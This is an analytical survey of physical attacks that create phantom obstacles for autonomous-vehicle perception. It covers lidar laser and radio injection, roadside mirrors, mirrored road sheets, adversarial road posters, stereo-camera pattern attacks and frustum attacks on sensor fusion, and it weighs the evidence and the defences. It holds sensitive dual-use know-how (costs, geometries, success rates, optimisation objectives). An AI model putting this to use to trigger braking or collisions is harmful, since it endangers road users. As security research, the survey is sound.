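With this method, Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16, forming a ring-shaped wall around the sensor. In another test they injected the shape of a pedestrian. They evaluated injection by the number of points and how well they could control the points' arrangement, so these results give little indication of how often a detector would report a phantom object.

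| Presented | Work | Points injected into a VLP-16 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | About 10 | Laser, one horizontal line |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | About 100, of which 60 stable | Laser, indoors, 8 degrees wide |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | About 200 | Laser |
| 2023 | PLA-LiDAR | Up to 4,200 | Laser |
| 2024 | Sato and colleagues | 6,131 to 7,950 | Laser, stationary, indoors and outdoors, 82 to 102 degrees wide |
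| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Over 16,000 | Radio-frequency signal, almost the full circle |

The table shows clear progress, but the counts are not strictly comparable. Jin and colleagues say that a comparison makes sense only for the same lidar model at the same rotation speed. A lidar that turns more slowly fires more pulses in each rotation, so the same attack adds more points to each scan. Also, only some of the counts include unstable points.

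The width of the affected area matters even more. At ten rotations per second, a VLP-16 takes about 29,000 measurements per rotation, or 80 per degree. In one indoor test, Sato and colleagues injected 6,523 points over 82.7 degrees, or 79 per degree, which is nearly every measurement in that sector. Jin and colleagues injected 16,500 points over almost the full circle, or about 46 per degree. Their total is higher because the radio signal affects the receiver whichever way it is facing, whereas a laser has to shine into it.

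A car 7 metres ahead takes up about 15 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view. At 80 measurements per degree, a VLP-16 can record at most about 1,200 points in that space, whether the car is real or a phantom. An attacker who injects more points than this can make the phantom wider or add more phantoms, but can't make a single car more convincing.

Test conditions can also skew results. An earlier laser study injected far fewer points outdoors than indoors and attributed the difference to daylight. Sato and colleagues found the opposite, injecting up to 7,950 points outdoors. They suspect that the earlier study's beam was poorly focused, which would mean that its low outdoor counts were due more to the equipment than to sunlight.

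### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Nearly all the injection results up to 2023 came from the VLP-16, which went on sale in 2016. Sato and colleagues gathered nine lidars, six of them newer designs, and reported injection results for seven. They injected at least some points into all seven but could create a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points injected | Chosen shape |
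|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The highest count, 19,182 points, comes from a lidar on which the researchers couldn't control the shape the points formed, so a high count doesn't by itself imply a convincing phantom object. The researchers had no laser suited to the OS1-32's unusual wavelength, so the very low count for that lidar is weak evidence about the effect of its timing randomisation.

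The VLP-32c's design happens to make it harder for an attacker to inject points in a chosen shape. The sensor fires two lasers at once, so one false pulse creates two points at the same distance, and the attacker can't move one without the other.

A lidar with timing randomisation varies the interval between its pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will fire. Because the interval changes with every pulse, each false point misses its intended distance by a different amount. Sato and colleagues used the intervals they measured to calculate a typical error of 1.5 metres for the Helios, 26 metres for the Horizon and 33 metres for the OS1-32. Even a 1.5-metre error would badly distort the shape of a phantom car.

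A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends a recognisable pattern and accepts only echoes that match it. The XT32 appears to send pairs of pulses and vary the gap between them. Random false pulses occasionally have the right gap, which is probably why the XT32 accepted 113 false points.

Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Sato and colleagues estimated how well the features would protect a detector by simulating injection attacks on recorded road scans, with a phantom car 0 to 14 metres ahead. Without randomisation, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against five detectors trained on the KITTI dataset. When the simulation included the timing errors of five newer lidars, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

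The result depended heavily on the data used for training. These are the rates for five versions of PointPillars:

| Training data | Success without randomisation | Average success with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft could detect a car from as few as 10 points, which may explain why scattered points were enough for them. The success rule was also very loose, since any box that overlapped the intended one at all counted. The nuScenes version reached 100% even when timing errors scattered the points over more than 100 metres, so the shape of the false points can hardly have mattered. Without a no-attack baseline, it is unclear how many of these boxes the attack caused.

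Pulse fingerprinting looked much weaker in the simulation. Sato and colleagues modelled it by keeping 100 random points of the phantom car, and the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. This may underestimate the protection, because the 113 points in the physical test were spread over a wide sector and only some of them would have fallen on a single car.

Stronger fingerprints reduce a lidar's range. Eye safety limits how much laser power a lidar can emit, so a longer pattern leaves less power for each pulse. Sato and colleagues estimate that dividing the power among N pulses reduces the range by a factor of about √N, so a pattern of four pulses would halve it. Timing randomisation does not reduce the range, and they recommend it for all future lidars. Cao and colleagues list other options, such as a narrower receiving angle, which also reduces range or sensitivity. A lidar could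 also skip a pulse at random and check whether an "echo" arrives anyway.

Jin and colleagues propose defending against radio-frequency signals with better shielding and circuits that cancel or filter out interference. They also injected a pedestrian shape into the RoboSense RS-16, even though they list it as a lidar with randomised timing, which complicates the case for timing randomisation. The injection may have worked because the RS-16 varies its timing too little to distort the shape. If so, buyers need to know how strong a lidar's randomisation is, not just whether the lidar has it.

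The 2024 tests left out frequency-modulated lidars and the private designs of companies such as Waymo. Injecting a chosen shape is also harder than disrupting real points, and Sato and colleagues could still remove objects on several newer lidars.

### Injection on moving vehicles

The physical tests described so far are weak evidence about attacks in traffic, where the lidar may be moving fast. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reviewed earlier experiments and found only a few with moving targets. In one injection test, the target moved at 0.4 km/h. In the PLA-LiDAR test, the attacker and the target drove side by side, so their relative speed was zero, and a person aimed the laser by hand from up to 15 metres away. Jin and colleagues tested their radio-frequency attack on a vehicle moving at less than 10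 km/h, but only for point removal.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that tracks a lidar automatically. They tested it on a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h, with attacks beginning as far as 110 metres away, and report injecting at least 1,000 points at that speed. This is well below the 6,000 points in the stationary tests, but it resolves one of the main objections to the earlier work, that nobody had shown an attacker could keep a laser on a fast-moving sensor.

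They also attacked a real vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. In this closed-loop test, the software's decisions moved the vehicle, which changed what the sensor recorded next. They report that both injection and removal had serious safety consequences. According to Zhang and colleagues, the injection result shows that 1,000 points arranged as a wall are enough to trigger emergency braking.

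A wall is much easier to fake than a car because the attacker doesn't have to reproduce a vehicle's outline or give each point its own distance. The pairing of points on the VLP-32c, which spoils a car shape, would barely affect a flat wall, whose points are all at roughly the same distance. A detector trained to recognise cars might ignore such a wall, but some driving software also stops for unclassified obstacles in the vehicle's path. The result therefore suggests that research on convincing car shapes may overestimate what an attacker has to do.

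The injection of 1,000 points at 60 km/h and the test with Autoware.ai were separate experiments, so they do not show a self-driving car braking from 60 km/h for a phantom. The closed-loop tests took place under controlled conditions. According to the project's website, the removal tests ran at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also say that timing randomisation still defeats injection that depends on predicting the lidar's pulses. They included such attacks because some self-driving cars may still carry older lidars. They got around pulse fingerprinting by sending pulses so rapidly that some match the expected gap, but they used this method to remove points. It is less clear whether a rough phantom wall could survive weak randomisation. An error of 1.5 metres, as on the Helios, would ruin the shape of a car but might leave a thick band of points across the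 lane.

The 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues adds evidence about newer detectors but not about newer lidars. It measures how detectors respond to phantom vehicles of 100 to 1,000 points in Waymo's driving data, on the assumption that an attacker can inject those points. The 2024 tests do not show whether that is possible with Waymo's own lidars, because they could not include them.

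## Phantom objects made with materials placed on the road

Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting protect a lidar only against light from other devices. Neither defence stops a reflective material on or beside the road from creating a phantom object, because the material reflects the lidar's own pulses. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) says that such defences increasingly block signal injection. It uses moving mirrors instead, though to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position.

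An upright mirror beside the road can add points, because it redirects pulses to a real object whose echoes then appear in the wrong place. A mirrored sheet lying on the road instead removes points, leaving an empty patch that some detectors classify as a car.

### Roadside objects detected as vehicles

An older approach uses a solid object that returns ordinary echoes but whose shape the detector mistakes for a vehicle. Yang, Tsai and colleagues published an attack of this kind with roadside objects in 2021. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the earlier passive attacks that add objects. Yang and colleagues tested it in a simulator and outdoors but measured only the detector's output, so their results do not show how a complete driving system would respond.

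Detectors also make this mistake without an attacker. *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) describes a real drive in which the LiDAR points from bushes along the right side of the road resembled vehicles. The system treated the bushes as vehicles moving into the car's lane, and the car stopped suddenly. When the researchers replaced the single confidence threshold with an adaptive one, the detector no longer reported the bushes as vehicles but still detected the real vehicles nearby.

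A mirror or mirrored sheet can make the detector report a vehicle in empty space, whereas the bushes were solid objects at the reported location.

### How a mirror puts an object in the wrong place

Most surfaces scatter light in many directions, and some of it goes straight back to the lidar. A flat mirror reflects a pulse in one direction only. If the pulse then hits a real object, part of the scattered light can return to the lidar by way of the mirror. The lidar times this detour as it would any other round trip and calculates the distance

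R = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, R is 9 metres. The lidar can't register that the light changed direction, so it places the point 9 metres away along the original beam, 4 metres beyond the mirror.

Together, the misplaced points form an ordinary mirror image. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, give the position p of each false point as

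p = q − 2[(q − m) · n]n

Here q is the real point that the light reached, m is any point on the mirror, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The term in square brackets is the distance from q to the plane of the mirror, so a point 3 metres in front of the mirror appears 3 metres behind it. The image keeps the size and shape of the real object.

According to Bouferroum and colleagues, the mirror in the 2025 tests reflected the approaching vehicle itself, so the detector received points from a real car where there was no car. This makes a convincing phantom much easier to produce with a mirror than with a laser, because the attacker doesn't have to imitate the points of a car.

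The phantom also moves at the same speed as the car, as a mirror image always does, so a tracker should calculate that speed for it. When the car brakes to a stop, the phantom stops too and stays there if the mirror is still in view.

### The outdoor tests and Autoware's response

Yahia and colleagues tested the mirror attack in a closed car park, using a vehicle with a 128-channel lidar on its roof. The vehicle approached a mirror at the corner of a junction from about 20 metres away, at 8 km/h. They combined three mirror sizes with three angles, and false points appeared behind the mirror in every trial.

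A larger mirror intercepts more beams and produces more points. At one angle, the highest count rose from about 25 points with the smallest mirror to over 400 with the largest. The mirror's size had no noticeable effect on the phantom's position, which depended on the angle and the mirror's distance from the vehicle.

The vehicle ran Autoware, with CenterPoint as its main detector. These were the detections for the three mirror sizes:

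| Mirror | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Unknown | Low |
| Middle | Car | 65% |
| Largest | Car | 74% |

Both car detections would pass a threshold of 0.5. A small number of points may also be enough for a detection. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* had already proposed that the sparse points of a distant or partly hidden car would still be detected as a car if they appeared close in front of the autonomous vehicle.

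In a further set of trials, Autoware drove the vehicle towards the largest mirror at 8 km/h. Whenever the attack succeeded, the vehicle stopped for the phantom. The mirror's angle affected when the phantom appeared. At one angle, it appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres from the mirror and had almost finished turning, and the vehicle braked very hard. At another, it appeared so early that the vehicle stopped before entering the turn.

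In the early stop, Autoware labelled the phantom an unknown object rather than a vehicle. It stopped anyway, much as it did for the crude wall of laser points in the earlier injection test. One likely reason is that Autoware also keeps an occupancy grid, a map of where solid objects are, whatever their class. The reflected points filled cells in this map even when CenterPoint did not report a car. An attacker with a mirror may therefore not need to fool the detector.

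These trials are good evidence that a real driving system can brake for a mirror phantom, but weaker evidence of how often it would, because Yahia and colleagues describe what happened in the successful attacks without giving a success rate. They tested only one family of lidars, in clear, dry weather.

### The simulated rear-end collision

To study a collision safely, Yahia and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They fitted formulas to the outdoor recordings to predict the number of false points, their position and the chance that they appear. As a simulated car approached a T-junction with another car behind it, a program used these formulas to add a cluster of points to the front car's lidar data.

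The first car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about one second, and the second car ran into it. The outcome was the same for all three reported mirror configurations, with about 200, 55 and 25 false points. Whether such braking causes a crash depends heavily on the following car's distance and reaction time.

This simulation warrants caution. The first car used one of CARLA's standard driving agents, not Autoware. The configuration with 200 points used the smallest mirror at an angle where that mirror produced at most about 25 points in the outdoor tests. The published formula makes the phantom's sideways position proportional to tan(2θ), where θ is the mirror's angle. This is undefined at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested, so the researchers must have calculated the position differently at that angle.

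Bouferroum and colleagues point out further simplifications. The simulated points formed a random cluster that did not follow the lidar's beams, and the simulation kept the real points that the mirror would have blocked. Their own version adds a virtual lidar at the mirror-image position of the real one, keeps only the returns whose path crosses the mirror, and moves them onto the real lidar's beams. When they compared this simulation with a recording of a real mirror indoors, the measured points near the phantom were typically 6 centimetres from the closest simulated ones.

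With Autoware driving, the simulated car stopped for the phantom in every attack without a defence. When another car was following, it hit the first one from behind. This is considerably stronger evidence than the 2025 simulation, since the false points obey the geometry of the mirror and a complete driving system braked in response. It doesn't show that any mirror would work, because Bouferroum and colleagues ran these tests at only two of the three angles. They chose the two that, at this junction, let the mirror stand clear of the car's path and still keep the phantom in view for long enough.

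### Recognising reflected points

A defence that looks for foreign pulses will miss a mirror phantom, because the false points come from the lidar's own light. Bouferroum and colleagues therefore designed MirrorGuard, a program that checks for physical signs of reflection. The line from the lidar to each false point passes through the mirror. Because the mirror is opaque, the light cannot have travelled straight to the point and back. The light also hits the mirror twice and loses power each time. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo keeps only ρ² of its power, or 64% for a mirror that reflects 80%.

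The measured phantoms were even dimmer than in this example, with about 14% to 17% of the reflectivity of their background. Darkness alone doesn't reliably identify a phantom, because asphalt and shaded surfaces can also look dark to a lidar. MirrorGuard first finds large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, then checks over several scans whether dark structures appear behind them. Once it confirms a phantom, it deletes the phantom's points before they reach the detector or the occupancy grid.

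On the nine recordings from the 2025 tests, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. In the closed-loop simulation with Autoware, it prevented every stop and collision. It requires a mirror that is large enough to be detected as a flat surface and bright compared with its surroundings, and a phantom that stays in view over consecutive scans. It does not cover curved or moving mirrors.

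### An empty patch that resembles a shadow

*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents Shadow Hack, which uses a mirrored sheet laid flat on the road. Light from the lidar hits the sheet at a shallow angle and reflects away from the sensor, so almost none returns from that part of the road.

Shadow Hack removes points, but it does so to cause a false positive, whereas Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone. Shadow-Catcher, a 2021 defence, looks for phantom objects that lack a proper shadow. Shadow Hack reverses the assumption behind that defence by creating a shadow without an object.

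Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the sheet on five lidars, where it removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of points on average. Results for two other materials varied more from one lidar to another.

They then simulated the attack on three detectors trained on KITTI, treating the sheet as a surface that returns no points. Against PointPillars, the attack succeeded in every scan between 11 and 21 metres in the main test scene, and in roughly 90% or more of scans between 12 and 19 metres in four other scenes. SECOND-IoU, a voxel-based detector, was vulnerable from about 8 to 23 metres. PointRCNN, a point-based detector, did not detect a phantom object at any distance.

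For the physical test, they placed a sheet on a real road and recorded 50 scans at each of five distances. They used the two detectors that had proved vulnerable in simulation:

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The lidar stayed in one place for each set of 50 scans, so the scans were nearly repeats of each other. A 98% rate means the detector reported a car in 49 of 50 scans from the same position, which is weaker evidence than 49 successes in 50 separate attempts.

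The attack also worked over a narrower range of distances in the physical tests than in simulation. At 15 metres, SECOND-IoU detected phantoms almost every time in simulation but none in the physical tests, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to noise in real lidar data. PointPillars detected physical phantoms at 10 and 15 metres but not at 5 or 20. If it would also detect them between 10 and 15 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cross the vulnerable stretch in roughly 0.4 to 1.1 seconds, depending on how far the stretch extends towards 5 and 20 metres. At ten scans per second, the tracker would have about 4 to 11 scans to confirm the phantom. The physical tests did not include tracking or braking.

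### Why a detector reports a car where there are no points

Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that the cause was in the training data. They counted the lidar points inside every box labelled "Car" in KITTI. Of the 28,242 boxes, 332 (about 1.2%) contained no points, and 2,820 contained ten or fewer. The labellers could also see camera images, and the researchers think the labellers were told to include cars completely hidden by other objects.

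A labeled box that contains no lidar points is a misleading training example. Training on it raises the detector's score for the box based only on the surroundings, such as a gap in the road surface. After enough of these examples, the detector may give a similar gap a high score even if no car is there.

This would explain why the detectors responded so differently. PointPillars processes an overhead picture and can respond to a blank area and its edges, whereas PointRCNN needs foreground points to propose a box, and a blank area has none. Kobayashi and colleagues give essentially this explanation, which is plausible, although they tested only one point-based detector.

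Kobayashi and colleagues then tested versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two datasets that label only objects with at least some lidar points. The attack failed against both. These datasets also differ from KITTI in other ways, including the lidars that recorded them, so to isolate the effect of the labels, they relabelled KITTI under a rule similar to that of nuScenes and repeated the test. The attack became much less effective, which is the best evidence that the labels matter. Removing only the empty boxes would still leave 2,488 boxes with one to ten points, which might account for some of the remaining effect.

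In simulations by Sato and colleagues, the versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft were the most vulnerable to scattered false points, so training on these datasets does not make a detector safer against every phantom.

Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the attack remains a concern because developers need labels for hidden cars to help a system track vehicles that briefly disappear from view. That is a good reason to keep the labels in a dataset, but a developer could presumably use them to train the tracker and leave them out when training the lidar detector.

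The success rates also depend on a low confidence threshold. Kobayashi and colleagues used 0.1, the default in the software that provided their detectors, and their published rates do not show how many phantoms would pass a threshold of 0.5.

### Rejecting boxes with too few points

Kobayashi and colleagues also propose a simple defence called BBValidator. It counts the lidar points inside each box the detector reports and discards any box with fewer than a set minimum. Points from the road could inflate the count, so BBValidator can raise the bottom of the box slightly before counting.

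They tested BBValidator on 111 scans in which the attack had succeeded. With the bottom of the box raised by 5 centimetres, a minimum of 8 points was enough to reject every phantom. If the bottom was not raised, the minimum had to be 19. On normal KITTI data, PointPillars had an average precision of 77.29%, and BBValidator changed this by no more than about 0.01 percentage points at any setting they tried.

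The defence may miss real vehicles at longer range even though it changes average precision only slightly. Some distant vehicles in AevaScenes have only five to ten points, and a minimum of 8 would discard those with fewer than 8. Kobayashi and colleagues found that raising the minimum occasionally made the lidar detector miss real cars, although a camera-based detector still found them.

The combined system reported a car whenever either detector did. In a simulated approach to the sheet, the camera-based detector reported no car in any of 80 frames, but PointPillars, the lidar detector, reported one in 33, so the combined system did too. Under this rule, the camera-based detector can detect a car that the lidar detector misses, but it can't remove a phantom that the lidar detector reports. Adding BBValidator removed all 33 false detections.

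BBValidator would not help against the mirror beside the road, because the mirror's phantoms can contain hundreds of points. MirrorGuard checks for reflected points behind an upright surface, so it would miss Shadow Hack, which produces neither. A car would need separate checks for the two attacks.

### What the attacker needs and what limits the attack

Neither method requires a laser, precise timing or a way to track a moving sensor, and the attacker can leave before the car arrives. The mirrors in the 2025 tests cost about $60. But the attacker must know where the car will drive and leave something visible there, which someone might notice and remove.

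The mirror attack is a black-box attack, because the attacker needs only a general idea of where the lidar is and no knowledge of the detector. Its main constraint is the viewing angle, since the phantom exists only while light can travel from the lidar to the mirror, on to the reflected object and back. A larger mirror can produce the phantom over a longer stretch of road, but it is harder to hide and easier for a program such as MirrorGuard to find.

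For Shadow Hack, Kobayashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the lidar model and can test the attack on a similar detector, without needing access to its internals. In simulation, a patch developed for one lidar also worked with two others, but at different distances. A lidar's beams meet the road in rings, and the attack works best where the gaps between the rings are similar to those the attacker designed the patch for. With one 128-channel lidar, it succeeded at 4 to 12 metres and at 21 to 30 metres, but failed between 14 and 18 metres, where the rings were closer together. A 16-channel lidar may place too few rings on the road to reproduce the shape of a shadow.

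Water also interferes with the attack, because droplets on the sheet scatter light back to the lidar and the patch is no longer empty. Wind can move the sheet, dirt can spoil its surface, and passing vehicles can bend it. Yahia and colleagues left the effects of rain and fog on their mirrors to future work.

The physical mirror tests used a vehicle travelling at only 8 km/h, and the physical Shadow Hack tests used a stationary lidar. The evidence about both passive methods in faster traffic comes from simulation. By contrast, researchers have injected laser points into a lidar moving at 60 km/h.

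## Phantom objects in camera-based and multi-sensor detection

Cameras should make a lidar phantom easier to catch. In the simulated test of Shadow Hack, for example, the camera-based detector never reported a car. But a camera is a useful check only if an attacker can't fool it too and the driving system discards lidar detections that the camera doesn't support. Researchers have found problems with both conditions.

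### How a single camera gives a distance

Each pixel in a camera image records light arriving along a line to the lens, and the surface the light came from could lie anywhere on that line. A camera-based 3D detector therefore has to estimate distance from patterns in its training data, such as how large a car usually looks and where its wheels meet the road.

The road is a useful cue because its geometry is simple. If the camera is at height h above a flat road, a point on the road at an angle α below the horizon is at distance h / tan α. For a camera 1.5 metres high, the road appears 10.6 degrees below the horizon at 8 metres and 7.1 degrees below it at 12 metres.

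The formula gives the wrong distance for anything that stands above the road, and one image may not show whether an object is flat or upright. A flat picture on the road between 8 and 12 metres away fills the same pixels as an upright panel that stands 8 metres away, is half a metre high and narrows towards the top. A real car is about three times as high, so the picture does not imitate one perfectly. The detector may still respond to textures and outlines that it learned to associate with vehicles. If it does, it will probably give the box the height of an ordinary vehicle, like the boxes in its training data.

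Detectors use these cues in different ways. BEVDet estimates a distance for every pixel, then uses it to place the image features on a grid viewed from above. BEVFormer starts with the cells of such a grid and collects the image features that line up with each one, without estimating pixel distances. Both then detect objects in the view from above, much as PointPillars does with lidar data.

### Posters that become vehicles

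The first physical attack to exploit this weakness used a poster that looks like meaningless graffiti. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack against Vision-based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a single poster on the road could make camera-based detectors report a non-existent object in many scenes and from various viewpoints and distances. They calculated which part of the poster would appear in each pixel of the image, which let them work backwards from the detector's output to the poster's colours and improve those colours step by step. They also masked the real objects in the training images so that those objects wouldn't interfere with the optimisation.

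Graffiti of this kind is easy for a driver to notice, and a developer can train a detector to ignore one fixed pattern. Several of the same researchers therefore developed AdvRoad, which generates many different posters that resemble the road surface. Wang and colleagues state its objective as follows:

maximise over δ: Σₓ Σₜ log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

Here δ is the poster, x is a scene, t is a position on the road, and R(x, δ, t) is the image of x with the poster drawn in perspective at t. From this image, the detector outputs a probability p for the intended phantom vehicle, y*. Summing the results over all scenes and positions has the same effect as averaging them.

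The logarithm heavily penalises a poster that fails in some positions. Suppose one poster produces the phantom with a probability of 0.9 in one position and 0.01 in another, for a total of about −4.7. A second poster with a probability of 0.4 in both positions has a total of about −1.8, so the optimisation favours the second poster. This suits an attack on a moving car, which views the poster from a different position in every frame.

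To make the posters look like asphalt, Wang and colleagues trained a second network on more than 2,000 aerial photographs of road surfaces and penalised posters that the network could distinguish from the photographs. They then adapted each poster to the scene where it would lie.

They tested AdvRoad on nuScenes images with three detectors, each in two versions that process the image with different networks. They made 2,000 attempts per version, with the poster 7 to 10 metres from the car. These are the success rates under the 2-metre rule:

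| Detector | No poster | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad | First poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

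The graffiti-like poster is by far the most effective, so AdvRoad's natural appearance makes it considerably less effective. But after Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the detectors on images containing the posters, AdvRoad succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the graffiti-like poster.

BEVDet4D combines several successive frames, but the results don't show that this consistently helps it recognise a flat picture. It resisted AdvRoad better than BEVDet did, but its ResNet-50 version was more vulnerable to the picture of a real vehicle.

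Much of AdvRoad's success depends on adapting it to the scene. Without that step, its success rate against the first version of BEVDet fell from 62.6% to 23.4%, below the 30.4% for an ordinary picture of a vehicle. An attacker who wants the higher rate needs images of the chosen stretch of road as well as white-box access to the detector.

The posters also transfer poorly to other detectors. Those made for BEVDet with Swin-T succeeded 25.5% of the time against BEVDet4D with the same image network, but only 10.5% against BEVDet4D with ResNet-50. Some posters made for BEVFormer worked 2.4% of the time against the BEVDet family, barely above the rate with no poster. A picture of a real vehicle requires no knowledge of the detector, so it may suit a black-box attacker better, although a driver would notice it more easily.

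### Physical posters and their short range

Wang and colleagues also printed a poster and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. The poster succeeded in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it had less effect than shade or indoor light, with success rates of 40.2% and 43.8%. These changes mostly shifted the reported box.

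Lighting probably matters so much because the poster differs only slightly from the road, so a small change in colour can erase the pattern. Wang and colleagues did not test the poster in rain or at night and expect it to perform poorly in those conditions. The physical results also lack a no-poster baseline, although the very low baselines on nuScenes suggest that chance detections would not explain most of the successes.

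The attack works only at short range. In further tests on KITTI images, the poster was most effective at 9 to 10 metres. At greater distances it covers too few pixels, and very close to the car, part of it may fall outside the image.

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 0.2 seconds to move from 10 to 7 metres away from the poster. A camera that records 12 frames per second captures two or three images in that time. Wang and colleagues expect a driving system to dismiss an object as noise if it appears in only one or two frames. The attack is therefore more plausible in slow traffic, since a car at 10 km/h takes about 1.1 seconds to cover the same 3 metres. Wang and colleagues measured only detections, so it remains unclear how often a car would brake.

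### Depth from two cameras

A stereo camera doesn't have to guess distance from the appearance of a single image. It takes two images from slightly different positions and measures how far each part of the scene shifts between them. This shift is called the disparity, and the distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses and d is the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.2 metres apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means a distance of 20 metres. A disparity of 20 pixels means 10 metres.

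To find the disparity, software searches the second image for the patch that best matches each patch in the first. Repeating patterns make this ambiguous, because several patches look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch between the two patches, x is the pixel, s is the pattern's repetition period and n is any whole number. If the pattern in the example repeats every 10 pixels, disparities of 10 and 20 fit about equally well. The software could place a surface that is really 20 metres away at 10 metres.

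*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., September 2026) shows that simple repeating patterns can control the reported distance of real obstacles. In tests on one commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 12 metres nearer or 20 metres farther away. The study covered two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras.

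They trace the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. This may explain the conflict with *DepthVanish*, where simply repeating a pattern on a patch barely changed the estimated distance (7.1 metres instead of the true 7). Repetition makes the match between the two camera images ambiguous, but the attack works only if the software selects the wrong match.

In a real driving test by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They also demonstrated the attack in the CARLA simulator at up to 40 km/h. Unlike the poster experiments, these tests included the driving system's response. The researchers found that existing defences did not work and proposed a new one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress suspicious distances.

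This attack changes where a real obstacle appears to be, so it does not create a phantom object in the strict sense. However, an obstacle that appears too near can make the car brake much as a phantom would.

A second camera view also fails to protect against some tampering with the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one of its two lenses. Part of the scene turned into a dense false surface much closer to the camera. This attack requires physical access to the car, but it shows that a clean image may not correct a damaged one when the software needs both to calculate distance.

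### What fusion does with a disagreement

Lidar and cameras measure different things, so combining them might protect against false detections better than using two cameras. If a poster makes the camera-based detector report a vehicle, a lidar would record flat road in the same place. Whether this prevents the false detection depends on how the driving system fuses the sensor data.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system compares or combines the resulting boxes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of real cars, independently of each other. If the system accepts a car that either detector reports, it misses only 1% of real cars, but it also accepts every phantom that fools at least one detector. If it requires both to agree, it rejects phantoms that fool only one, but misses 19% of real cars. The true figures would differ because the same distant or partly hidden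 cars are difficult for both sensors. The trade-off exists whichever sensors are used. Shadow Hack succeeded against a late-fusion system that accepted objects reported by either detector.

In early fusion, the system combines sensor data before it detects any objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common version in which the software projects each lidar point onto the camera image and attaches the visual features of the matching pixel to the point. The detector then uses both the position and the appearance of each point. It may give a low score to points that form the shape of a car but look like empty asphalt, though no explicit rule requires it to.

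Other designs fall between these two. Some merge features after each sensor's data has passed through part of a network. Others first find an object in the camera image and then search only the lidar points in that direction.

### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues found that injecting lidar points without regard to the camera image rarely worked against most of the fusion detectors they tested. They then designed an attack that leaves the camera untouched and adds lidar points where the image already contains a car.

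A box around a car in a camera image corresponds to a pyramid of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of such a pyramid is called a frustum, which gives the frustum attack its name. A single image doesn't show where in the pyramid the car is, so an attacker can inject points several metres in front of or behind the car that still line up with it in the image.

In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 randomly arranged points about 7 metres behind it. The fusion detector, Frustum PointNet, placed its box around the 20 false points and detected nothing at the real car's position. The camera image correctly showed a car in that direction, but the detector used this to support a detection at the wrong distance.

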